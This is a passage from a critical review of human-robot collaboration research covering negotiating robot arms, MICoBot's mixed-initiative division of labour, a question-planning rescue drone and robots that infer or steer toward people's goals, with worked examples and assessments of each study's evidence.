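Ferrari, Benzi and Secchi (2022), in *Bidirectional Communication Control for Human-Robot Collaboration*, built a robot arm that can make such a counter-offer. A person gives the arm a task through an Amazon Alexa speaker, and the arm first tries it in simulation. If it can't do the task within its limits, it works out which limits it could loosen and asks the person whether to go ahead with those limits loosened.

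### An arm that proposes an alternative

Ferrari and colleagues write each limit as a control barrier function, h, which is positive while the arm respects the limit and zero when the arm reaches it. For an obstacle, a simplified version is h = d² − D², where d is the arm's distance from the obstacle and D is the smallest distance allowed. The controller chooses joint speeds that satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −h

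so the arm has to slow down as h gets close to zero. If D is 30 cm, the arm can approach the obstacle at up to 16 cm per second from 50 cm away, at about 5 cm per second from 35 cm, and not at all from 30 cm.

An object 20 cm from the obstacle is therefore out of reach. When the simulation shows this, the robot runs it again with the softer limits loosened. It can relax the distance it keeps from an obstacle, but not the range of a joint. If the task now works, the robot tells the person which limit is in the way and how far it would have to relax it. The robot goes ahead if they accept and waits for another command if they refuse.

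Twelve people from the laboratory tried the arm on a job in which a small mobile robot blocked its way. The job took 96 seconds on average, versus 115 for a version that took commands but made no proposals (p < 0.001). The version without proposals often abandoned a task without giving a reason, and the researchers then added a penalty of 1.5 times the failed task's average duration, so these figures are not purely measured times. They chose the 1.5 multiplier by judgement and do not report how much of the 19-second gap the penalty accounts for. They also did not test a robot that only says an obstacle is in its way, which might have been enough for the person to move it.

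This arm makes proposals only in reply to a command. *Collaborative Conversation in Safe Multimodal Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ferrari, Pupa and Secchi, 2024) describes a successor that can also start the conversation. Safety rules force the arm to slow down when it moves towards someone close by. The robot simulates the rest of its path, and if the person's position would delay it badly, it warns them so that they can step aside. It gives this warning only once per movement, even if the person stays put.

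In a test with 12 people, assembling LEGO parts took an average of 150 seconds with the new system and 196 with the 2022 one. The robot's downtime fell from 70 to 35 seconds. The new system also recognized pointing gestures and could hold longer conversations, so the warnings may explain only part of the gain.

### From a sentence to a division of labour

Both of these arms negotiate how the robot should do its part. Yu, Li and colleagues, in *Mixed-Initiative Dialog for Human-Robot Collaborative Manipulation*, address who should do which part. Their 2025 system, MICoBot, runs on a wheeled robot with an arm that helps someone at home with tasks such as packing a gift. The dialogue is mixed-initiative, meaning either partner can lead it, and either can also suggest splitting a step. *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI* (2026) describes control in such arrangements as shifting with context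 and capability instead of being assigned in advance.

Suppose the robot asks someone to open a package and they answer, "You do it, I'm busy." A language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, receives the conversation, the positions of the objects and the list of steps in the task, then writes a short program. One part of the program turns the person's words into a constraint, here that the robot has to open the package. The other part determines how to choose the next action, for example whether to reply first.

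A planner runs this program. It checks every way of dividing the remaining steps between the two partners (256 ways for eight steps) and picks the best one that satisfies the constraints. An executor then carries out the next action, either by moving the robot or by having GPT-4o write a sentence.

In this example, no division of the steps works, because the package needs scissors and the robot can't use them. MICoBot's planner then drops the constraint the person stated most recently, and the robot tries to persuade them to agree. The robot arm of Ferrari and colleagues, by contrast, asks for permission before loosening its own limits.

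MICoBot groups steps together to keep conversations short. For example, "assemble the wheels" covers fetching the drill and attaching the wheels, and the robot mentions these steps separately only when it needs to negotiate over them. In simulation, the success rate fell from 64% to 48% when the robot discussed every small step.

Yu and colleagues checked 59 of the programs that GPT-4o wrote during six trials, and 53 (90%) were correct. Each trial needed about ten programs, so if errors were independent, only about a third of trials would have none. MICoBot completed a far larger share of its trials, so many of the errors must have been harmless.

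### Weighing the robot's time against the person's

The best division is the one with the lowest total cost, where each step costs

T_R if the robot does it, or α × T_H / p if the person does it.

Here T_R and T_H are the expected times the robot and the person would need. The effort factor α is how many seconds of the robot's time one second of the person's time is worth, and p is the estimated probability that the person will agree to help.

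If a step would take the robot 60 seconds and the person 10, and α = 3, the person's weighted time is 30/p seconds, where p is the robot's estimate of the chance that they will agree. The robot asks when this is less than its own 60 seconds, which happens when p is above 0.5. If the person is certain to agree, their weighted time is 30 seconds and the robot asks. At p = 0.4 it rises to 75 seconds, so the robot does the step itself.

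In the trials with real people, α was 10. Asking about this step would then count as at least 100 seconds, so the robot would always do it alone. It would ask only about steps that it does very slowly or often fails at. The robot's expected times come from about 100 simulated attempts at each action, in which a failure counts as the maximum time allowed. If an action takes 40 seconds when it works, fails half the time and has a limit of 300 seconds, its expected time is 170 seconds. With α = 10, the robot would ask if p were above 0.59.

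The system assumes that people never fail at a step. It estimates how long a person would take by asking a language model for the step's duration and adding the time to walk from the sofa.

Dividing by p amounts to assuming that the robot asks until the person agrees, and that each refusal takes as long as doing the step. A refusal takes only a few seconds, so the formula makes the robot stop asking reluctant people sooner than the lost time justifies. That may be a sensible allowance for annoyance, but Yu and colleagues do not base it on measurements of how annoyed people get.

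MICoBot estimates p from the tone of the conversation. In one trial, the estimate fell to 0.05 after the person refused twice and rose to 0.8 once they had started helping. A friendly "thank you" also raises it. Over 33 estimates, the average error was 0.11, measured against the share of requests the person had accepted so far. That share is a rough benchmark early in a trial, when it may be based on one or two answers.

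Nanavati, Mavrogiannis and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Human Helpfulness with Individual and Contextual Factors for Robot Planning*, estimate the same probability from how busy people are instead of how friendly they sound. They had 140 people do chores in a virtual office while a lost robot kept asking for directions. People led it to the right room in response to 29% of its requests. The researchers fitted the model

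P(help) = 1 / (1 + exp(−f)), with f = h + c₁ + c₂b + c₃bρ

where h is the person's own helpfulness, b is how busy they are at that moment and ρ is how often the robot has recently asked. The constants come from the data. Because ρ appears only multiplied by b, frequent asking has no effect on someone with free time, and it puts people off more the busier they are.

A robot that planned with this model scored about 1.5 times as well as robots whose models left out either the person or the situation. It asked for help less often but got more of it. MICoBot doesn't measure how busy people are, so it learns that someone is busy only if they mention it.

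### The trials in a mock apartment

Eighteen people took part, six for each of three tasks. Each person sat on a sofa across a coffee table from the robot and could do their own work, helping as much or as little as they liked. They did the task once with MICoBot and once with a robot controlled by a language model alone, in random order. The language model had the same description of the task, the conversation so far and a list of the robot's skills. Its instructions gave finishing the task priority over saving the person effort.

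| Task | Steps | Completed with MICoBot | Completed with the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a package and pour it into a bowl | 5 | 6 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Assemble a toy car | 8 | 4 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Pack a gift box | 8 | 4 of 6 | 0 of 6 |

Overall, MICoBot teams completed 78% of the tasks, compared with 28% for the baseline (p = 0.007). They also completed 94% of the steps on average, compared with 58%. Except for one trial, the difference in completed tasks comes from the two longer tasks.

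With MICoBot, the person did 38% of the steps and spent 94 seconds of effort per trial, compared with 23 seconds with the baseline. This lower effort helped the baseline score higher on the researchers' chosen secondary measure, success per second of human effort, and its lead came from the short bowl task.

Participants still preferred MICoBot, by 14 to 4. If the two robots were equally appealing, a split at least this uneven would happen about 3% of the time. Participants rated MICoBot higher for communication (3.7 against 2.3 out of 5) and for awareness of its own limits (3.9 against 2.6). They also thought it came closer to asking for the right amount of help, even though it asked about three times as often.

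An earlier version of these results gave success rates of 61% for MICoBot and 0% for the baseline. The car and box figures have not changed, but the bowl figures have risen from 50% to 100% for MICoBot and from 0% to 83% for the baseline, apparently because the researchers repeated the bowl trials. The baseline never completes the bowl task in *All User Study Dialog Transcripts (Baseline)*, from RobIn Lab, the Texas group behind MICoBot, so those transcripts seem to come from the earlier trials.

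### The scissors and the tissue paper

RobIn Lab's *All User Study Dialog Transcripts* covers MICoBot's part of the study. In one bowl trial, the robot brings the bowl and the package and asks the person to open the package with the scissors on the coffee table. The person points out that there are no scissors there, and the robot offers to fetch them if the person will do the cutting. The person says the robot should do both. When the robot explains that it can bring the scissors but can't open the package with them, the person agrees to cut, and they finish the task.

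RobIn Lab's *Mixed-Initiative Dialog for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026), the project's web page, describes this as the robot convincing a reluctant person, which is only partly right. The person's first "refusal" corrected the robot, which had asked them to use something that wasn't there. They did then try to hand over the whole job, but changed their mind when they learned that the robot couldn't do it. The robot succeeded by telling them this and by doing part of the work.

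The exchange about the tissue paper went worse. The robot had put the paper in a gift box, and the person said it would be nice if the paper lay flatter. The robot put the toy car on top of it. The person offered to straighten the paper if the robot would hold the car. The robot replied that it could not put the lid on the box and asked the person to do that. The person repeated the offer, and this time the robot said it could not wrap the ribbons. The person gave up and put on the lid, and the two finished the box.

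Lifting the car back out was not a step in the plan, so MICoBot could not represent the offer. It responded as if the person were talking about the planned steps. Its replies were polite and grammatical, which made the misunderstanding harder to spot than an error message would have. In Clark's terms, the person and the robot never grounded the offer, because the robot's answers did not show how it had understood the person. The trial still counted as a success because every planned step was complete.

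GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a newer language model would probably have understood the offer. It could then have explained that the robot could not lift the car out, but adding that step would have required a different planner.

The baseline had the opposite fault. When the same person asked it to straighten the paper, it said it would but then tried to put the car in, so the person had to straighten the paper themselves.

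### How much the dialogue contributed

The study does not show, as Yu and colleagues' conference poster states, that mixed-initiative dialogue improves real-world success compared with dialogue that only one side can start, because the baseline could also ask for help and people could speak to it whenever they liked. People started nearly as many exchanges with the baseline (2.3 per trial) as with MICoBot (2.9). The robots differed more in how often they spoke up themselves, which was 0.9 times per trial for the baseline and 3.6 for MICoBot.

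The baseline stayed quiet largely because it misjudged what the robot could do. In all six gift-box trials, it eventually assigned the robot a step it could not do, putting on the lid in four trials and cutting tape in the other two. It had a list of the robot's skills but lacked MICoBot's estimates, based on simulated attempts, of which steps the robot could do and how reliably. The same poster attributes MICoBot's lead over the baseline to these estimates, which seems the better explanation. A language model given the same estimates would have been a much fairer baseline.

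Knowing what is possible was not enough, however. The researchers calculated an expected success rate of 44% if the robot did every step at which it had any chance of success and a fully willing person did the rest. This rule would have succeeded 80% of the time on the gift box, compared with MICoBot's 67%, but only 11% of the time on the car, where the robot had to ask for help even with steps it could sometimes do. Deciding when to ask for this help depends more on the objective described above than on free conversation.

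The researchers did compare one-sided with two-sided initiative in simulation, using a simulated person with different moods and levels of willingness:

| Version of MICoBot | Successful runs out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Either side can start an exchange | 51 |
| Only the robot can | 46 |
| Only the person can | 4 |
| Either side can, but the robot does not estimate p | 50 |

The poor result when only the person could speak first is expected, because a robot that can't ask for help gets stuck at the first step it can't do. The relevant comparison for mixed initiative is 51 against 46, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large nearly half the time. The advantage also came entirely from simulated people who usually or always refused requests; letting the person speak first made no real difference with more willing ones.

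Estimating p made almost no difference to success either, although Yu and colleagues call a correct estimate critical. The estimate may matter more for avoiding annoyance, which a simulated person doesn't feel.

Dialogue may help more when partners can't see what each other is doing. In *Dynamic Task Allocation with Dialogue* (Groholski, Gu and Gopalan, 2026), pairs of software agents cooked in a simulated kitchen while new orders arrived. An agent spoke when its uncertainty about who was doing what passed a set fraction of the maximum. When agents could see only part of the kitchen, those that talked finished 18 time steps sooner on average than those that didn't. The two groups did about equally well when they could see everything.

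By that reasoning, dialogue in MICoBot's apartment should add little information about the objects, since both partners can see the table. It can still add information about what each partner is able and willing to do. The kitchen agents didn't need this information because they never refused work. They could also send messages without penalty, and every message arrived, so the simulation probably overstates how useful talking would be to a person and a robot.

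### Persuading a reluctant partner

People accepted 55% of MICoBot's requests at first and 86% after negotiation. With the baseline, which negotiated much less, acceptance rose only from 70% to 75%. Nikolaidis and colleagues' table-carrying robot raised compliance by giving a command or a reason, whereas MICoBot can also change its request.

After a refusal, the robot often offered to do part of the job, such as fetching the drill if the person would attach the wheels. The transcripts suggest that this was its most effective tactic. People accepted the offer immediately in five trials and declined it in three, but in two of those three they later agreed to much the same split.

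The rise to 86% probably overstates how persuasive the robot was, because its first request often included work it could do itself. For example, asking someone to "assemble the wheels" included fetching the drill, so the robot's later offer to fetch it looked like a concession. Starting with a large request and then making a smaller one is an old sales technique, but here it resulted from how the planner groups steps. People might have refused less often if the robot had begun with "I'll get the drill, could you attach the wheels?"

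If the person still refused, the robot could plead. In two gift-box trials it said it lacked the capability and added, "I know you didn't want to do it, but can you please do it?" One person, who had asked why the robot couldn't wrap the ribbons itself, gave in. The other wanted to see the robot "put in the effort" first and asked it at least to fetch the ribbons. The robot could fetch them and had offered to moments earlier, but the trial ended there because the researchers stopped any trial in which someone twice refused the same step that the robot couldn't do.

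That rule is the only limit on how far the robot presses people. The objective doesn't penalize asking again after a refusal, except through the effect on p, and doesn't allow the robot to leave the task unfinished because the person would rather not do it. It also treats every refusal as unwillingness. A refusal from someone who can't grip a drill lowers p in the same way as a refusal from someone scrolling through social media, and the robot may plead with both. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of effort leaves out how much people enjoy a step and how physically able they are to do it.

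Liang, Ricci and colleagues (2025) set a stricter limit on repeated requests in *I Can't Help Myself!*. Their robot asked strangers for directions in university buildings, and its operator did not ask again once somebody had declined or ignored it. This is workable in a busy corridor, where somebody else will soon come along. At home, there may be only one person who can open the package, so a second request is more useful but also harder for that person to avoid.

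In *Persuasive robots should avoid authority*, Saunderson and Nejat (2021) had a robot try to change people's answers in tests of attention and memory. The robot was more persuasive as a peer than as an authority figure, possibly because people felt that an authority threatened their autonomy. MICoBot's constant thanks and "let's do this together" fit the role of a peer, which may make it pleasant to work with but may also make refusing feel ruder.

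User satisfaction is weak evidence that a robot has left people free to choose. In a small pilot in *Exploring persuasive interactions with generative social robots* (2025), one participant found the robot not persuasive at all but followed all three of its suggestions. *Knowledge Isn't Power* (2025) argues that people may hand decisions to social robots out of trust and convenience. MICoBot's participants had also come to the laboratory to work with a robot, and were told in the instructions that they would occasionally help it. Someone at home could well be less willing to help by the tenth request of the week.

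The safest persuasion in these trials was the robot's statement that it could not use scissors, which was true and relevant and left the person to decide what to do. For this to work, the robot has to be right about its limits and state the one that matters. But in a toy-car trial, the drill fell on the floor and the person twice asked the robot to pick it up. Both times, the robot answered that it could not put the wheels on the car.

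### One plan, one step at a time

MICoBot assumes that the steps and their sequence are fixed before work begins. The person can negotiate who does each step but not what the steps are, so they can't ask the robot to bring a cold drink on its way back from the fridge. The simulated agents of Groholski and colleagues come closer to allowing this because they divide the work again whenever a new order arrives. But those agents can handle only types of order defined in advance, and they still couldn't flatten a sheet of tissue paper.

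The two partners also can't share a step. One person asked the robot to hold the loose end of the tape while they pulled it. The robot thanked them for putting the tape on the box, which they had not yet done.

Finally, only one partner works at a time. In another gift-box trial, the person proposed to close the lid while the robot fetched the ribbons from the other table. The robot agreed but stayed where it was until the lid was on. If closing the lid takes 20 seconds and fetching the ribbons takes 60, taking turns requires 80 seconds, while working simultaneously requires only 60. MICoBot's objective adds up the cost of every step, so it doesn't account for the time saved when steps overlap. To plan overlapping steps, MICoBot would need to know which steps depend on one another. Yu and colleagues suggest replacing the fixed list with a tree of steps, in which either partner could start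 any step whose prerequisites are complete.

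## Choosing which questions to ask, and learning goals without asking

MICoBot and its partner both know what a packed gift box looks like, so they only have to agree on who does each step. Many robots start with less information and may not know what the person wants or whether the route is clear, so they have to decide what to ask about and what to work out by watching.

*Knowing When to Ask* (Fang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a search-and-rescue drone that can ask questions or learn goals without asking, though not within the same task. Its operator gives spoken orders such as "Pick up the medicine and deliver it to the injured person", which leaves out where the medicine is.

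### An unclear order and an uncertain route

The drone identifies its destination first, because the destination determines which obstacles matter. A language model drafts a plan and gives each object on the drone's map a probability of being the one the operator means. If several objects pass a threshold, the drone narrows the list by comparing their sizes or distances, picking one at random, or asking the operator. It repeats this until each part of the task has one target.

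Next, the drone looks for paths. Suppose it has detected a fire and a net but isn't sure it can get past either. It uses a version of A\*, a standard search algorithm that finds the shortest path by extending the most promising partial path first. Fang and colleagues add to each partial path a list of the uncertain obstacles that must be passable for the path to work.

For example, the shortest route might be 10 metres long and require both the fire and the net to be passable. A 14-metre route might require only the net to be passable, and an 18-metre route might require neither. The search finds them in that order and stops at the third, since a longer route could never be useful. It would discard a 16-metre route that required the net to be passable, because the 14-metre one is shorter and assumes no more. If an uncertain obstacle affects none of the remaining routes, the drone never asks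 about it.

### The cheapest way to ask

The drone now has to learn which route it can use, at the lowest expected cost in questions:

V(s) = min over U of [λ₁ + |U|λ₂ + E V(s′)]

The state s records whether each obstacle is passable, blocked or unknown, and U is the set of obstacles to ask about in the next message. The penalty is λ₁ for each message and λ₂ for each obstacle in it, which the operator has to check. E V(s′) is the expected penalty for any questions still needed after the answer. V is zero once only one route is possible. The drone solves the equation exactly by dynamic programming, computing V once for each state and reusing the result. Five obstacles give 3⁵ = 243 states.

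Suppose that the short route needs both the fire and the net to be passable, and that the alternative is a longer route that is certainly clear. The fire has a 0.1 chance of being passable and the net 0.5. With λ₁ = 1 and λ₂ = 0.5, a question about one obstacle costs 1.5, so the options are:

- Fire first: 1.5 + 0.1 × 1.5 = 1.65
- Net first: 1.5 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 2.25
- Both in one message: 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 2

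The drone should ask about the fire first, because nine times out of ten the answer will rule out the short route and no more questions will be needed. A drone that always asked about what it was least sure of would start with the net and ask more questions on average.

The best choice also depends on the penalties for interrupting (λ₁) and checking (λ₂). Asking about the fire first has a lower expected penalty than asking about both together when the chance that the fire is passable is below λ₂/(λ₁ + λ₂), which is one third here. In their simulations, Fang and colleagues set λ₁ to 10 and λ₂ to 1, which lowers the threshold to one eleventh. The chance that this fire is passable would then be just above the threshold, and the expected penalty would be 12.1 for asking about the fire first and 12 for asking about both. Bundling questions makes sense when the penalty for interrupting is this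 large compared with the penalty for checking.

The equation can be used to choose between questions, but not to decide whether to ask one at all. It leaves out the length of the routes, so the drone would interrupt its operator even if the detour were only 10 centimetres longer. Kaupp's rule, under which a robot asks only when the expected benefit outweighs the burden of asking, would prevent this.

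*MIGU* (2026) describes a manipulation robot that does make this comparison. The robot acts on the most probable interpretation of an instruction unless asking the best yes-or-no question has a higher expected value. But MIGU allows only one question, so the robot cannot plan a follow-up as the drone can.

Fang and colleagues also assume that the operator's answers are correct. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) models a less reliable helper, who gives a robot the right diagnosis of its failure 80% of the time, an uninformative answer 15% of the time and a wrong one 5% of the time. With the paper's costs, a robot whose own diagnosis is right 40% of the time should ask, because its expected cost is 5.4 if it asks and 7.0 if it acts. At 80%, it should act, because the expected cost is 3.0 if it acts and 4.8 if it asks. The two expected costs are equal at about 59%.

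The drone has no such break-even point for obstacles, because it always asks until it knows the route. This makes it fairly robust to its own bad estimates. If it misjudges how likely the fire is to be passable, it asks more questions than necessary but still finds the right route. It may fly into the fire, though, if the operator is wrong about it. The drone's estimates matter more when it is choosing a target, because it removes any object that falls below the threshold from the list before asking anything.

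### What the questions saved

Fang and colleagues compared the drone, which chose its questions by cost, with one that never asked and one that asked about every uncertainty. In 25 simulated scenarios, each run five times, the drone that never asked succeeded in 71% of the simple cases and 40% of the complex ones. The other two always succeeded, but the drone that chose its questions by cost asked 56.8% fewer than the one that asked about every uncertainty.

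The researchers then flew a real drone in an indoor space 12 metres long, with a mannequin as the injured person. They gave it three spoken commands, planned each one five times and flew one of the resulting plans. Two of the commands didn't say which box held the medicine, and the system that never asked questions sent the drone to the nearest box, which was meant to be an obstacle. That system succeeded on one of the three commands. The other two succeeded on all three; the one that asked everything averaged 2.7 questions, and the new system averaged 1.3.

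This is the 51.9% cut in "interaction cost" that Fang and colleagues report. It counts questions rather than the weighted cost V, and amounts to 1.4 fewer questions per command. The drone that asked everything was also easy to beat, since it checked both possible obstacles before looking for a route. A drone that asked only about obstacles on its shortest route, one at a time, might have done nearly as well as Fang and colleagues' system. With only two uncertain obstacles in the room, the optimal ordering could improve little, so most of the reduction probably came from leaving out irrelevant questions.

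Only some of these questions concern intent. "Which box do you mean?" is about what the operator wants, and CommPlan's "Where are you going?" is similar. But with "Can I fly past the net?", the robot is asking the operator for information about its surroundings to supplement its own sensors.

### Reading motion instead of asking

The drone's other mode is for working alongside a person, and uses no speech at all. Some tasks need only one partner and others need both. For each unfinished task, the drone computes a score from the person's position and direction of movement:

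score = exp(−αd + βc)

Here d is the person's distance from the task in metres, and c is 1 if they are heading straight for it and −1 if they are heading directly away. The researchers set α to 0.3 and β to 1. If a person is walking away from a task 2 metres behind them and towards one 4 metres ahead, the scores are e^−1.6 ≈ 0.20 and e^−0.2 ≈ 0.82. On this evidence alone, the farther task has a probability of about 80%. The drone blends each new score with its earlier belief so that one odd step doesn't change its prediction.

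If the most likely target has a probability of at least 0.5 and needs both partners, the drone goes there too. If the person can do that task alone, the drone takes a different one.

In the physical tests, a person drove a ground robot by remote control. The drone gave the person's actual target an average probability of 74.3%, and its top guess was right 95% of the time. The pair finished in 20.6 seconds on average, 25.4% less time than with a drone that ignored the person and always flew to the nearest unfinished task. This comparison shows that paying attention to the person saved time, but not whether watching is better than asking.

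Liu, Hamrick and colleagues (2018), in *Goal Inference Improves Objective and Perceived Performance in Human-Robot Collaboration*, had already found a clear benefit from inferring goals without asking. Their robot predicted a person's next goal from their ongoing motion and changed its plan to fit. Teams performed significantly better, and participants preferred this robot to one that didn't adapt. Chang and colleagues' cup experiment, where the robot used hand motion to recognise a choice early, produced much weaker results, perhaps because the robot eventually learned the choice in every condition.

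The type of task determines which mode the drone uses. If the person hesitates between two targets, the drone can't ask which one they want, even though its other mode has a voice interface. Fang and colleagues plan to connect the two modes so that the drone asks when its confidence in what it sees drops.

### Steering a person towards a revealing choice

A person's motion shows where they are going next but may reveal little about their final goal. Someone fetching a tomato could be making salad, stew or pasta sauce. In *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2026), the robot steers the work towards a *critical decision point*, where people with different goals would act differently next.

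The robot needs a list of possible goals and, for each goal, a "policy bank" of ways in which people might reach it. By averaging over the bank, it gets π̄ᵢ(a | s, H), the probability that someone with goal i takes action a in situation s after the history H. It then measures how much the goals disagree about the person's next action:

M(s, H) = Σ D(π̄ᵢ, π̄ⱼ), summed over every pair of goals i and j

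D is any symmetric measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities, such as total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences. Total variation is 0 when the probabilities are identical and 1 when the two goals have no likely action in common. A situation counts as a critical decision point when M exceeds a chosen threshold.

In a simple example, two recipes, salad and stew, are equally likely at first. While the onion and the tomato are still on the shelf, someone making salad fetches the onion next with probability 0.5, and someone making stew does so with probability 0.4. Otherwise they fetch the tomato. The disagreement is only 0.1, and seeing the person take the onion raises the probability of salad from 0.5 to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.4) ≈ 0.56. If instead all the shared ingredients are on the counter and only the kale is left to add, someone making salad puts it in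 the bowl 90% of the time and in the pan 10% of the time, and someone making stew does the reverse. The disagreement is then 0.8, and seeing the kale go in the bowl raises the probability of salad from 0.5 to 0.9.

The robot makes this moment come sooner by doing the shared steps itself. If it fetches the onion and the tomato, the person has fewer neutral moves left and soon has to make one that indicates the dish. The robot's planner looks four moves ahead, alternating between robot and person, and keeps the five most likely actions at each move, which gives up to 625 sequences. It scores each sequence on how well it suits many recipes and on how much it would change the robot's belief about the dish. In the cooking task, the second score compares beliefs directly instead of computing M.

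### Thirty recipes and two cooked meals

Ghose and colleagues tested the robot in simulation on 30 recipes, with three trials of each. They counted the steps the pair took beyond the average of 18.7 that a recipe needed. They also ran two case studies with a real robot arm, mock ingredients and one of the researchers as the cook.

| Method | Extra steps in simulation (average) | Extra steps for a real smoothie | Extra steps for a real parfait |
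|---|---|---|---|
| Critical decision points with history | 0.70 | 1 | 3 |
| Largest immediate gain in information | 7.02 | 7 | 8 |
| Critical decision points without history | 9.46 | 7 | 8 |
| Updating beliefs without steering | 11.0 | 10 | 10 |

The version without history judged each situation on its own and combined items that no recipe used together, such as a glass and a mixing spoon. Seeking the most information right away led one robot to commit to specific ingredients too early, and it fetched an onion for the smoothie.

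Even with the new method, the simulated robot kept guessing the wrong dish until about halfway through the recipe. This did little harm because many of its early actions were useful for several dishes. Ghose and colleagues then removed one score at a time. When the robot considered only how widely useful its actions were, it predicted the recipe well but took unnecessary steps. When it considered only the change in its belief, it took fewer unnecessary steps but predicted poorly. These results are the opposite of what one might expect, and suggest that the robot learns the dish mainly by leaving the steps that reveal it to the person.

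The simulation favoured the method. The simulated cooks never made mistakes or changed their minds, and they chose their steps from the same task models that produced the robot's training data. They also took turns with the robot and could not wait, whereas a real cook could avoid the decision point by stopping to check the recipe. In the physical trials, the researcher knew what the robot was trying to do. The method is meant to spare people from speaking, but the researcher had to describe each action aloud because the robot couldn't recognise actions by sight. Better vision would remove that need.

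### Asking compared with inferring

BALI, an earlier cooking robot from the same Yale group, allows a more direct comparison. Ghose and colleagues gave it a person's general preference, such as "something sweet and healthy", which it combined with the actions it saw. It could also ask questions such as "Do you want something warm or chilled?" The researchers counted the extra steps caused by the robot's mistakes across 967 simulated meals.

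| What the robot had to work with | Mistakes without questions | Mistakes with questions |
|---|---|---|
| Known recipes, actions only (earlier decision-point method) | 2.12 | – |
| Known recipes, actions and preference | 1.92 | 1.64 |
| Known recipes and ways of cooking them, actions and preference | 0.12 | 0 |
| Unknown recipes, actions only | 11.75 | – |
| Unknown recipes, actions and preference | 4.90 | 4.10 or 3.12, depending on the language model |

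When the recipes were known, asking questions reduced mistakes by about 0.3 per meal, while knowing the usual ways of cooking each dish reduced them by 1.8. Questions helped more when the recipes were unknown, but combining the person's actions with the preference they stated at the start helped even more. The stated preference was not enough on its own, since a language model that had it but no planner made about 13 mistakes.

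These figures don't show whether BALI would beat the newer decision-point robot. The older decision-point method made 2.12 mistakes in this simulation and 9.46 in the newer one, so scores from the two aren't comparable. Nobody has yet tested the newer method against a robot that asks.

The table does show how much depends on knowing the possible goals. The original decision-point method needs a list of them, so for unknown recipes the researchers had to substitute a language model that scored the next actions. A list can also make a robot overconfident. The probabilities of the listed dishes always add up to one, so a robot that sees someone making an unlisted soup may become nearly certain that it is stew. If it asked "What are you making?", it would at least hear a word that isn't on its list.

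A robot that helps the same person for several days can use what it learns one day to ask less the next. *PACT* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a household robot that helped simulated people for 12 one-hour steps a day over several days. Before acting, the robot could ask about the person's overall intent or the specific help they needed. Robots that asked generally inferred both better than one that never asked, especially when they saw only a video of the first of five steps, with no description.

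He and colleagues also propose a score for whether the questions were worthwhile:

utility = accuracy / (1 + questions per step)

A robot that is right 60% of the time without asking scores 0.60. If asking at every second step raises its accuracy to 80%, its score falls to 0.53, and it would need 90% accuracy to get back to 0.60. The score penalizes every question equally, whether it is a short one such as "Tea?" or a request for a long explanation. A language model with a few examples in its prompt was accurate but asked the most questions. Two versions trained to decide when to ask were also accurate and asked fewer.

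### Influence without an announcement

When a robot asks a question, the person knows it is seeking information, an advantage that none of these scores include. A cook who finds the onion and tomato already on the counter probably won't realise that the robot fetched them partly to see what the cook would do with the kale.

*Responsible Personalisation* (2026) describes manipulation as using a robot's personalised behaviour to influence people regardless of their interests, or even against them. The cooking robot doesn't seem to fit, since it is trying to help and the person still gets the dish they wanted. But its influence is easy to miss. *Knowledge Isn't Power* distinguishes the force of an influence from its salience, which is how much people feel that a decision comes from outside rather than from themselves. The person would probably feel that reaching for the kale was entirely their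 own decision.

The method also works without the person's cooperation. Ghose and colleagues used it in a game of hide-and-seek, where a robot drove its opponent towards places that would reveal the opponent's route. In the physical trials, the robot caught a researcher's robot in 27 time steps on average, compared with 51 for a robot that simply chased its opponent. This is fair in a game, but the technique can also expose a goal that someone would rather keep private.

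In the kitchen, the more likely harm is to someone who hasn't decided what to make. They might fetch the onion and tomato because both salad and stew need them, and use the time to choose between the two. If the robot fetches the ingredients instead, the person has to choose sooner. The model can't represent this indecision because it gives the person one fixed goal from the start. If the robot asked, the person could say that they don't know yet.

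The robot might solve much of the problem by announcing, "I'll get the things that most dishes need. Could you start on whatever is special to yours?" This would tell the person what the robot is doing and might reveal the dish just as quickly. Ghose and colleagues suggest combining their method with language, but mainly so the robot can learn more from the person.

### When the first instruction isn't what the person meant

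Asking assumes that people can say what they want, but their instructions often contain details that they don't care about. Suppose a nurse tells a robot to get medication from the pharmacy, take it to room 1201 and give it to the patient. If the robot meets the patient in the corridor and follows the instructions literally, it will go to the empty room first and then come back.

*Distill* (Li and Porfirio, 2026) presents a web interface that helps people separate what they meant from what they said. The user first describes the task in their own words, then builds a list of steps from a menu. The software removes steps that the robot would work out for itself, and the user can put them back. For each remaining step, the user says whether the action itself matters or only its result. Finally, they mark which steps can happen in any order.

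Sixty-one people tried the interface online with a simulated hospital. Half received a fixed task, in which a patient had to have ibuprofen and a doctor had to have an X-ray file, in either order, yet 77% of this group used words such as "then" or "next" in their instructions. The others chose their own task. Of these, 22 used words that suggested an order or a group, but only 13 later arranged any of their steps to match. Wording is therefore a poor guide to whether the order matters, which is a good reason to ask.

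The software's filter cut the average list from 9.5 steps to 4.5 for the fixed task, and from 5.9 to 3.1 for people's own tasks. To test whether the shorter instructions were also more flexible, Li and Porfirio moved the items around the hospital at random and had a planner work out what the robot would do. For the fixed task, plans averaged 25.1 steps with the original lists and 17.8 with the final versions, a 29% reduction. For people's own tasks, plans were 17% shorter.

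Most of this gain came from the automatic filter. When users reviewed its choices and said which actions mattered, there was no significant further reduction. But a shorter plan is not necessarily closer to what the user wanted. Of the 30 people who chose their own task, 17 changed the filter's result and 12 restored at least one step. One participant wanted medication to go to the doctor rather than the patient, to avoid liability. Another said that "the procedure is more important than the end result for me", because a robot with too much freedom might make mistakes. The researchers didn't measure whether the final plans respected such wishes better than the automatic ones.

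Distill also assumed that the user's original list was right. For the fixed task, 7 of the 28 usable lists did not achieve both results, and neither the filter nor the later questions corrected any of them. The plan lengths for that task exclude these seven people. The interface asked which steps mattered and in what order, but it never asked the user to confirm a description of the expected outcome. A question such as "The patient will have the ibuprofen, but the doctor won't have the X-ray. Is that right?" would have given them a chance to notice the mistake.

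## BRIDGE: an assistive arm that confirms changes and asks for clarification

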